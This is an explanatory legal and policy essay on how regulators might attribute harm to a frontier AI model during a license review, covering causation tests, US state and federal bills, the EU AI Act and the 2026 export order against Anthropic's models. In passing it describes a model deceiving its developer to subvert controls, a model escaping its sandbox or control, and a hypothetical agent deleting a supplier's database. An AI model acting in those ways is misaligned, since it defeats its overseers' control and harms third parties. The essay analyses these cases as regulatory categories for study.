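# Attributing real-world harm to a frontier AI model when its developer's license is under review

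## What is a license review, and why does it turn on causation?

A license for a frontier AI model would be a government permission that a company must hold to release one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems and to keep offering it. In a license review, a regulator formally re-examines a license it has already granted, and may then take no action, impose new conditions, or suspend or revoke the license. Regulators routinely hold such reviews in aviation and medicine, where the license holder has usually flown the plane or treated the patient. With AI, the developer (the company that trained the model and holds the license) has seldom done the damage itself. Usually someone else typed the request, built the product or altered the model. A regulator that reopens a license because of a harm therefore has to decide whether the model caused it.

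OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of frontier regulation by the think tank CSIS. The federal government then turned against regulation, and a consensus has since emerged for a milder policy, under which developers would write and publish safety frameworks explaining how they test for and limit dangerous capabilities.

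### The steps after a license is granted

No US statute yet lays down a review procedure for AI models, so the steps below follow the general pattern of licensing law.

1. **Incident report.** The developer, or someone else, tells the regulator about a serious event. Several US laws and bills use the term "critical safety incident" for an event that a developer must report.
2. **Opening of a review.** The regulator decides whether the report justifies a formal inquiry. Most reports presumably would not.
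3. **New conditions.** The license stays in force, but the developer must change something, for example by tightening a safeguard or by restricting a risky capability to customers it has vetted.
4. **Suspension.** The developer must stop offering the model for a time, either while the inquiry runs or until it meets the regulator's conditions.
5. **Revocation.** The permission ends, and the developer would have to apply afresh.

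A regulator does not have to take these steps in order. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act, ordinarily entitles a license holder to written notice and a chance to fix the problem before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke the license. It makes exceptions for willful violations and for cases where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A serious AI incident could easily fall under the safety exception, and the developer would then lose its customers before anyone had established what the model did.

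Suspension also depends on the developer being able to switch the model off. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. This emergency power would not be tied to a license.

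### Where licensing stands in December 2026

No enacted law in the United States licenses frontier AI developers. California, New York and Illinois have gone furthest, with statutes that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares these statutes. A regulator in those states may learn of an incident, but it has no license to review.

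*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals before Congress at the start of December. Each would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The paper describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime. Under that bill, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would carry out the evaluations. Schiff announced it on December 3 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.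 Emergency halting orders would be available almost at once under that draft, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Any such law has to specify how closely a model must be linked to a harm, and how sure the regulator must be of that link.

In a voluntary accord separate from the bills, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised the White House that they will form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and will have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Their records might one day help an investigator reconstruct an incident, but no license depends on a company keeping its promise.

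### Approval without a license

Developers have nevertheless been clearing major releases with the administration since the summer. Adam Conner describes the sequence in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order stating that its section on frontier models did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models. On June 26 OpenAI, at the government's request, limited access to its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models and declined to publish it.

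Conner concludes that these steps amount to licensing in all but name. His think tank openly opposes the administration, and much of his article is about how a president might abuse the power. But Hashim and colleagues, writing about something else, take the same view of the facts when they say in passing that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

The export order is the nearest thing the United States has had to the suspension of a frontier license. Anthropic described it the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a directive to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. It disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed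 that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export license for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but it had never sent one that covered every foreign national in the world. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Commerce thus imposed a license requirement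 overnight on products that had not needed a license.

Commerce relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept Fable 5 restricted (Fortune, 2026). On June 30 it dropped the license requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the Commerce Secretary told the company that a license was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models.

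Within 18 days there was a suspension, a partial reinstatement, a set of conditions and a full reinstatement. By Anthropic's account, the episode involved no harm. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. It said that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

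This last point is about the baseline, the alternative against which a model's contribution is measured. Fable 5 had helped someone find flaws in software compared with having no AI at all, but if Anthropic was right, it had added nothing compared with GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the comparison with GPT-5.5. Because the government did not disclose its reasoning, outsiders cannot tell which baseline officials used, or whether they used one. They also cannot rule out that the government singled Anthropic out. Just Security reported speculation that it had, since the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February. A published finding on what the model had contributed, and compared with what, would have helped answer that suspicion.

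### The chain from developer to victim

Most harms involve the actions of several people or companies. Suppose a developer trains a model and sells access to it. A software firm, the deployer, builds the model into a programming assistant for small businesses. A freelance programmer, the modifier, fine-tunes the model behind the assistant, training it further on his own examples until it stops refusing to write attack code. His version is a derivative model. A thief, the user, pays him for access and has the derivative model write a program that locks up a hospital's records until the hospital pays. An ambulance has to drive on to a more distant hospital, and the patient inside dies.

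Real cases often skip a link. The thief might have used the developer's own chatbot. Or the model might have been open-weight, meaning anyone could download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run or alter it outside the developer's control. The same person could then modify and use the model on a machine the developer knows nothing about.

Lawyers divide the question of whether the model caused the harm into two parts. **Cause in fact** is whether the model contributed to the patient's death. Investigators answer this with evidence such as the logs of the thief's requests, his skill as a programmer and the other tools he had. **Scope of responsibility**, which courts often call proximate cause, is a legal limit on which harms a party must answer for among those it caused. Here, the freelancer's tampering and the thief's attack are both intervening acts, which are later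 choices by other people that come between the developer's conduct and the harm. Someone has to judge whether these acts relieve the developer of responsibility.

The two halves can have different answers. The logs might prove that the thief could never have written the program alone, which would settle cause in fact but not the developer's responsibility. Or the developer might have carelessly released the model with weak safeguards, but the thief bought his program ready-made from another criminal, so the model did not contribute to this death. The two halves are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. When a developer's spokesman tells a regulator that "a criminal did this, not our model," he seems to be reporting a fact, but he is usually making a claim about scope.

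Three tests compete for the factual half:

- **But-for test:** the model caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it.
- **Substantial-factor test:** the model caused the harm if its part in producing it was more than trivial, even if other causes would have sufficed.
- **Material uplift:** the model counts as a cause if it significantly raised a person's chance of causing the harm, compared with what that person could have done using a stated set of other resources.

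Suppose the thief could have got an equally good program from a rival company's model within the hour. The but-for test would clear the developer's model because the records would have been locked anyway, but the substantial-factor test would not, because the developer's model wrote the program that locked them. Whether the model provided material uplift depends on whether the person who chooses the stated set of other resources includes the rival's model in it.

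### How a review differs from a damages suit

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, developed the first two of these tests for damages suits, in which a victim asks a court to make someone pay for an injury. Causation connects the defendant to the victim, and without it the defendant has no more reason to pay than anyone else. A regulator reviewing a license decides whether the developer may keep offering the model, not whether to compensate a victim, so the harm matters mainly as evidence of what will happen if the developer continues to offer it.

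A regulator can sometimes act without showing causation. A health inspector can close a dirty kitchen before anyone falls ill, and a developer that broke a condition of its license could lose it even if no one was harmed. The June order seems to have worked in roughly this way, on a fear about safeguards. Those are sensible grounds for action, and a licensing statute would probably include them. But a review that begins from a harm has to consider causation, because so many people use the model. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Some of those users will commit serious crimes, and investigators will find the model in their histories much as they find a search engine. If any trace of the model were enough to justify a review, the regulator could reopen the license every week.

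Causation also matters because suspending a model prevents the next harm only if the next attacker would have been worse off without it. In the hospital case with the rival model an hour away, suspension sends the next thief to the rival. The availability of alternatives was also an issue in June. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) observed that Chinese open-source models were beginning to show cyber capabilities similar to those of the major American labs. A serious objection to relying on this reasoning is that several equally capable developers could each point to the others, and the regulator could then never act against any of them. But a regulator that ignores the alternatives may shut down a product without protecting anyone.

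A license review doesn't require a victim to sue, so it can also consider harms that would never reach a court. Victims may not know that a model was involved, or each may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The regulator can also continue its review after a private settlement that would end a lawsuit.

The largest difference is who bears the outcome. The losing defendant in a lawsuit pays the damages, while a suspension falls on every user of the model, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. In June those users included the National Security Agency, which Nextgov reported had been using the latest build of Mythos. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, complained that the controls restricted only organizations that urgently needed to test their own systems. Leaving a dangerous model on the market spreads harm just as widely, over people who may never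 have used it, so the breadth of a suspension is a reason to use narrower remedies rather than to always do nothing. The first relaxation of the June order restored access for around 100 organizations while everyone else waited, and a license condition could similarly reserve one dangerous capability for vetted customers. A mistaken finding about cause does less harm when the regulator can act this precisely than when its only tool is a shutdown.

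## How do laws and bills word the link between a model and a harm?

Laws and bills on frontier AI rarely name a causal test. Most use short phrases such as "materially contribute", and whoever applies the law must work out how strong a link the phrase requires. No American statute licenses AI developers, so these phrases now mainly determine which events a developer must report. A future licensing law would probably reuse them, since legislators have been copying them from bill to bill with small changes.

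### From "caused or materially enabled" to "materially contribute"

The older phrase, "caused or materially enabled", appears in California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon resulting in mass casualties. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model carried out under limited human oversight also counted if they led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, as did other harms of comparable severity. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties".

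The word "enabled" extended the bill to misuse. When a thief gets a model to write attack code, the developer can argue that the thief, rather than the model, caused the damage, but it is much harder to argue that the model did not enable it.

A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law, *California SB 53* (2025). Its central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

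"Contribute" is arguably a looser verb than "enable". Enabling something means making it possible, which suggests that it could not have happened otherwise, while a contributor may be one of several. If the thief could have got the same program from a rival's model within the hour, the developer's model plainly contributed to the attack, but it is debatable whether the model enabled it. This argument from ordinary usage is not strong, because people often say "enable" when they mean "help".

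SB 1047 also refers to harm that the model causes or enables, whereas SB 53 refers to harm that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model contributes to. A developer can still be covered by SB 53 when someone else runs the model, because the law defines "deploy" to include making a model available to third parties for use, modification or copying. SB 1047, which was vetoed, reached much the same position through a separate exclusion for harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

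Legislators probably did not give the new phrase a precise meaning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, describes catastrophic risks in its synopsis as those that "would result in" more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Contributing to 50 deaths is different from resulting in them, but the analysis uses the statutory wording further down without commenting on the difference.

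New York and Illinois followed California. New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, used the phrase "caused or materially enabled", set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, and had a clause on intervening human actors. Later amendments rewrote the act along the lines of California's SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws require the damage to arise from a "single incident", while an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, did not.

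The federal bill closest to California's wording is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill uses the same phrase, "materially contribute", and the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Its list of what the model must have done differs slightly, adding cyber weapons to the other weapons and replacing "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available".

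That small difference can matter more than the causal verb. Only one patient died in the hospital attack, which is far below every American threshold. If the thief's program had instead spread through a software supplier to 200 hospitals and 60 patients had died, SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack, because it included models that give precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. SB 53 probably would not, even if the model's contribution were beyond dispute. Its weapons clause omits cyber weapons, and its cyberattack clause applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, but the thief was in charge. The case would be closer if he had given one order and left an AI agent to run the attack for a week. The July FRONTIER Act would cover the attack, provided the model's help was not publicly available and the 200 infected hospitals count as a single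 incident. SB 1047 avoided the single-incident problem by referring to a "series of cyberattacks".

### What "material" means

SB 1047, SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act do not define "materially enabled" or "materially contribute". The FRONTIER Act defines a "material modification" of a developer's safety framework as a significant change to it. By analogy, a material contribution would be a significant one, but "significant" is no more precise than "material".

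Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act assigns anyone to define the phrase. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to three definitions every year, but all three concern which models and companies the law covers. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write criteria for when a modification is substantial or material, but it doesn't mention contributions. The meaning would have to come from court decisions or from how officials handle incident reports. In California those reports are exempt from the public records law, so outsiders might not learn how officials were interpreting the phrase.

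Each of the three tests is therefore a plausible reading of the phrase. A developer's lawyer would argue for the but-for test and a victim's lawyer for the substantial-factor test. A safety researcher would probably prefer material uplift.

SB 53 requires developers to report harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Read literally, that requires a foreseeable and material risk beforehand, one of the listed acts by the model, a material contribution by the developer's conduct, and a resulting harm. Foreseeability normally belongs to scope of responsibility, not to cause in fact. Because SB 53 includes it in the definition of a reportable event, a developer can argue that it need not report a disaster nobody foresaw under this heading, although regulators presumably most want to hear about such disasters.

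The definition also leaves partial disasters unclear. Suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but prompt treatment limits the deaths to twelve. One could say that the catastrophic risk materialized and twelve deaths resulted from it, or equally that the risk was of more than 50 casualties and did not materialize. A regulator deciding whether to reopen a license would surely want to know about the twelve deaths, so a licensing statute that uses this language should specify whether such cases count.

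### Harm done in combination with other software

People seldom use a frontier model by itself. A deployer builds it into a product with a search tool, a database and perhaps other models, and an attacker combines it with hacking programs. All three texts have an exception for such combinations, which contains the best clue to what "materially" means.

SB 53 excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The July FRONTIER Act repeats this almost word for word. Although harm without a material contribution was never covered, the exclusion implies that a model can be part of a combination that causes harm and still not contribute materially. "Materially" must therefore require more than mere involvement. The minimum could still be low, since a test that excluded only trivial contributions would fit the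 wording.

Suppose the thief buys a finished program that locks hospital records and uses the developer's model only to correct the spelling in his ransom note. The model is one component of the scheme, but the hospital would have turned the ambulance away however the note was spelled. SB 53's exception should therefore apply to the death.

When a model worked together with other software, SB 1047 excluded the resulting harm unless the model had materially increased "the other software's ability" to cause it. This test compares the other software with and without the model. If the thief uses the model to find the hospital with the weakest defenses and the fewest staff on a Sunday night, the locking program is no more capable than before, so the developer could have invoked SB 1047's exclusion. The developer would have much more trouble using the SB 53 version, because choosing the target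 contributed to the harm even though it did not improve the program. An opposing lawyer might reply that, under SB 1047, a program aimed at the right target is more able to do harm, and the word "ability" is loose enough to allow that reading.

Neither version is a general defense for developers whose models are used in other companies' products. If the model supplied the dangerous part, the additional software does not excuse the developer. A separate exclusion covers information that is already publicly accessible.

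### The European Union's "directly or indirectly"

The EU AI Act uses a much broader phrase and sets a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to the death of even one person, serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

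The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, written for high-risk systems, explains indirect causation with cases in which a person acts on the system's output. If a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on the result and chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly led to the harm, even though the doctor made the decision. These cases involve people who trust a faulty output, whereas a thief who uses a model to write attack code gets the output he asked for. The developer's model could be said to have indirectly led to the patient's death, but the definition refers to an "incident or malfunctioning", and a model that competently writes attack code has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

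The act's definition of a serious incident is also written for AI systems rather than models. According to CSIS, the EU scrambled to modify the act to address generative models. As a result, the act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These developers have to apply a definition written for finished products to a model that may be a component of thousands of products.

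Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. That threshold suits reports, because a mistaken report does little damage. It would be a weak basis for revoking a license, and the act does not use it as one. The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, including the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

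### Incidents that need no harm

Some events must be reported even if nobody was hurt, and the causal phrases matter much less for these. SB 1047 went furthest, covering any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm by one of four routes: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of the controls on it, or unauthorized use of it to cause or materially enable critical harm.

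SB 53 lists four types of critical safety incident, and only one can occur without harm. In that type, a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Theft of the model's weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the added injury requirement among the changes made to address opposition concerns, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

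The July FRONTIER Act removed the injury requirement again. Unauthorized access to weights, loss of control and deception of the developer would each be reportable even without harm. The essay *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, whose author is not a lawyer, points out that the loss-of-control clause sets no casualty or dollar threshold and does not require catastrophic risk to be shown. It infers that any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox would qualify. That seems a fair reading, because the bill does not define "loss of control". It would make many laboratory mishaps reportable, most of them minor. This is probably tolerable for reporting, since officials can ignore minor reports. But if the same list automatically triggered a license review, a developer that tested its models aggressively would face more reviews than one that hardly tested them.

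None of these lists fits the alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026 well, because a jailbreak involves neither theft of weights nor deception by the model. SB 1047's clause on the critical failure of controls is the closest match, but officials would still have had to show that the failure demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Anthropic's reply that other public models could find the same software flaws would have been an argument that it did not.

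### What a finding sets off

| Text | Causal phrase | Harm threshold | Reportable without harm | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "caused or materially enabled" | Mass casualties, or $500 million for some harms | Four types, if they raise the risk of critical harm | Report within 72 hours; fines and injunctions for violations |
| SB 53 (in force) | "materially contribute" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Deception of the developer | Report within 15 days; fines up to $1 million for violations |
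| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | "materially contribute" | As in SB 53 | Deception of the developer | Report within 72 hours; fines up to $1 million for a first violation |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | "materially contribute" | As in SB 53 | Access to weights, loss of control, deception | Report within 72 hours; possible extra assessment; fines for violations |
| EU AI Act | "directly or indirectly" | One death or serious harm to health, among others | None in the definition | Report; separate powers to fine or withdraw |

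Under the American texts, developers are fined for breaking a rule, for example by failing to report, and not for the harm itself. Causation still matters, because to fine a developer for not reporting a disaster, the government has to show that the disaster was reportable, which means showing that the developer's conduct materially contributed to it. The developer is also the first to apply this test, since the deadline runs from its own discovery or reasonable belief, and it has an obvious interest in reading the test narrowly. Members of the public can also file reports in California and under the FRONTIER Act, which gives some protection against too narrow a reading.

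One penalty in SB 1047 came closer to liability for harm. If a developer's violation caused death, bodily harm or property damage, the penalty could reach 10% of the price of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest original model the bill covered, which would have cost just over $100 million to train, the first penalty could have reached about $10 million. The clause set no threshold of mass casualties, so the death of the one patient at the hospital would have been enough. But the state would have had to show that the developer broke a duty, for instance by taking too little care over safeguards, and that this failure led to the death. A developer that had met all its duties would have owed nothing under this clause, however much its model had helped the thief.

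SB 1047 included a provision that would be very useful to a license regulator. It would have required developers, before release, to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that a model's actions and any resulting critical harms could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to it. Developers might have complied by keeping logs or marking outputs. SB 53 has no equivalent, so an investigator in California depends on whatever records the developer chose to keep.

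Stop orders are worded differently again because they concern future harm. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of that risk includes "materially contribute", so the Secretary would have to find a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to a disaster. A past disaster would be evidence, but neither necessary nor sufficient. The order would have to identify the acts or circumstances that create the risk, and it could be limited to particular users, purposes or means of access. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The June order against Anthropic, which had no published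 reasons, would have met few of these requirements.

The AI Kill Switch Act also covers what a model might do. Congressman Ted Lieu describes its subject as AI systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm. Officials could apply that test of capability to a model that had never hurt anyone. The phrase also makes it harder to see the baseline of what an attacker could do without the model, because a model that gives him nothing he could not get elsewhere can still, in one sense, cause a catastrophe.

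### The bills of late 2026

The newest proposals rely less on harm thresholds and more on approval or safety standards. The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, requires approval before a model is released, when there is no incident to attribute. Causation would become a question only if the regulator later reconsidered its approval because of an incident.

Besides safety standards, the SAFE AI Act draft has a liability rule. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This suits cases where an AI agent goes wrong, for example when a firm tells an agent to tidy up the firm's files and it deletes a supplier's database. The firm did not want this and the supplier had no contract with the developer, so under ordinary law the supplier might struggle to recover its loss from the developer.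 The rule's scope depends on whose intentions count. If an action is unintended only when the user did not intend it, the rule does not cover the thief's attack on the hospital, because he wanted it to happen. If it is enough that the developer did not intend it, the rule covers nearly every criminal misuse. The first reading seems to fit the rule's purpose better, since the rule is aimed at what models do by themselves.

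Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte is not formally on the new bill, according to Hashim and colleagues, although Trahan has said they are still talking. Her July summary described a ban on new state requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The new version does not preempt stronger state laws. If it passed in that form, a developer could face a federal definition and several state definitions for the same event.

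### When an auditor's license depends on attribution

The July FRONTIER Act would have licensed independent verification organizations, the outside auditors that the largest developers would have had to retain, rather than the developers themselves. Large developers would have had to file a yearly disclosure statement before operating a frontier model, but it would have contained little more than names, addresses and owners. The bill's clause on when an auditor loses its license comes closer than anything else in these texts to a rule for attributing failure between two parties.

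The Under Secretary's regulations would have to require revoking an auditor's license if models it had verified failed to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The auditor could keep its license by showing that it had identified the relevant weakness in a report and recommended corrective action that would have been adequate. It would also have to show that the failure was "attributable to" the developer's failure to carry out that action, "and not to any deficiency" in the auditor's own work.

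Suppose an auditor discovers that any customer can use the developer's fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals. The auditor recommends that the developer vet customers first. The developer declines because this would reduce sales, and a freelancer then makes a version that helps people build weapons. The auditor can keep its license by producing its report. It would lose the license if it had recommended only a warning on the sign-up page, because that would not have been adequate. It would also lose the license if it had missed the weakness, even if no competent auditor could have found it at the time.

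Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor can therefore lose its license under this clause over a dangerous model that never did any damage. A disaster also does not prove that the mitigation was unacceptable, because the model's expected benefits may have outweighed its risk on the evidence available at the time.

The clause contains a but-for question, roughly whether the failure would have occurred if the developer had followed the advice. It is stricter on the auditor than that question alone. If the developer ignored good advice but the auditor's testing was also careless in a way that mattered, the defense seems to fail, because the failure is partly attributable to a deficiency in the audit. The auditor also has to prove its case, whereas normally the agency would have to justify revoking a license.

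Such a rule gives auditors a reason to report every weakness they can think of and recommend expensive remedies, so that they have a documented defense. But they would also have a commercial reason to do the opposite, since the developer hires them. The bill's reporting schedule would at least create good evidence. After an assessment, the developer would have 14 days to state in writing what it would do, and the auditor would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that was adequate.

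The bill would protect the auditor much more from lawsuits than from the regulator. It would give the auditor immunity from claims for loss "caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" a catastrophic risk that materialized. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury "proximately caused" by the auditor's willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill's causal language is very broad where it protects auditors from lawsuits and narrow where it exposes them. It uses "materially contribute" and "attributable to" for other purposes.

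Trahan's revised bill still relies on independent verification organizations, so it needs a rule for auditors whose advice the developer ignored. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not discuss the July clause. The July text had no similar defense for developers, such as one for cases where a deployer ignored a developer's warning, because developers had no license that could be revoked.

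## Would the harm have happened without the model?

The but-for test is the ordinary legal test of cause in fact, and a regulator whose statute named no other test would probably start with it. A standard modern wording comes from section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American tort law. It treats conduct as a factual cause if the harm "would not have occurred" without it (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*). Robertson (2009), in *Three Arguable Mistakes*, says the test is dominant because it is close to our intuitive idea of causation.

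In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), Massachusetts's highest court chose the but-for test for most negligence cases, including those with several alleged causes. Justice Kafker estimated that more than two-thirds of American jurisdictions require but-for causation in most cases. A nurse practitioner had missed the blood clots in the lungs of a patient who later died. The jury found her negligent but did not find that her negligence caused the death, apparently because it believed an expert who said that an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing. A developer could likewise break a license condition without causing the harm under review.

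### Applying the test to the hospital attack

An investigator would take four steps:

1. Define the harm, for example the death of the patient in the ambulance.
2. Define the conduct, which might be releasing the model, releasing it with weak safeguards, or opening its fine-tuning service to anonymous customers.
3. Imagine the events again with that conduct removed or corrected and everything else unchanged. The thief keeps his motive, his skills and his money, and the hospital keeps its poor defenses.
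4. Work out whether the patient would still have died.

Suppose the thief's computer shows that he tried for five months to write the program himself, failed, and had a working version two days after he first paid the freelancer. The patient would probably have lived if the model had not existed, so the model is a but-for cause. The thief, the freelancer and the hospital manager who kept no backup are but-for causes too. Kafker stresses that a harm can have any number of factual causes and that a defendant need not be the only one. The developer therefore cannot rule out the model as a cause merely by showing that a criminal was involved.

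Whether the model caused the harm can depend on how the harm is defined. If a rival's model would have given the thief his program an hour later, the records would still have been locked, but this patient's ambulance might have arrived before that happened. If so, the developer's model was a but-for cause of the patient's death, though not of the attack. A regulator should probably define the harm as the attack, because the delay would have changed only which patient suffered.

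### Which world without the model?

The third step depends on a harder, less obvious choice about what "without the model" means. The phrase can describe a world with no AI at all, a world that lacks only this model, or a world in which this model has working safeguards.

Without any AI, the thief would have a search engine, some criminal forums and his own modest skill. This baseline doesn't change when a rival developer releases a new model. Comparing against it shows how much AI has added to crime, which a legislature would want to know when deciding whether to license AI at all. But a decision about one license can't create a world without AI. The comparison will also become more artificial as people use AI for everything, like asking what a burglar would have done without a telephone.

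When the decision is whether to suspend a model, there is a strong argument for comparing the actual world with one that lacks only that model, because that is the world a suspension would create. To attribute a past attack, the regulator would count the rival models available on the day of the attack, but to predict the effect of a suspension, it would count those available now. The disadvantage of this comparison is that a developer's responsibility depends on what its competitors happen to be selling. The first company to release a dangerous capability is a but-for cause of the resulting attacks until a second company catches up. The second company may never be a but-for cause, so it has less reason to install safeguards.

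Negligence law generally uses the third baseline. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that a plaintiff must show that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury, not just that the defendant's product did. If a developer skipped some safety tests, the plaintiff must show that the tests would have led the developer to withhold the model or fix it. This baseline suits a review in which the developer has broken a license condition, because a finding of causation also identifies what the developer needs to fix.

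*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example that uses two of these baselines. A criminal uses a model to build a computer worm. He could not have built it without access to the model, or if the model had had reasonably effective safeguards, so both comparisons count against the developer. The baselines give different answers when a rival's model would have helped him, or when the safeguards would have failed.

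*City of Piqua v. Morris*, a 1918 Ohio case that Wright (2003) discusses at length in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, is a close precedent for cases where even good safeguards would have failed. A city had allegedly built too few drains into an embankment and neglected those it had. The worst storm in the state's history then flooded the plaintiff's land, but the water would have overflowed even a well-kept embankment. The city was not liable. A developer with careless safeguards could similarly argue that a thief was skilled enough to get past good ones.

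That argument is troubling if nobody knows how to build good ones, because the developer of an uncontrollable model would then never be a cause. Ramakrishnan answers that courts can treat the decision to release a product as careless in itself when the remaining risk is unreasonably large. The corrected conduct is then not releasing the model, so the investigator returns to the second baseline.

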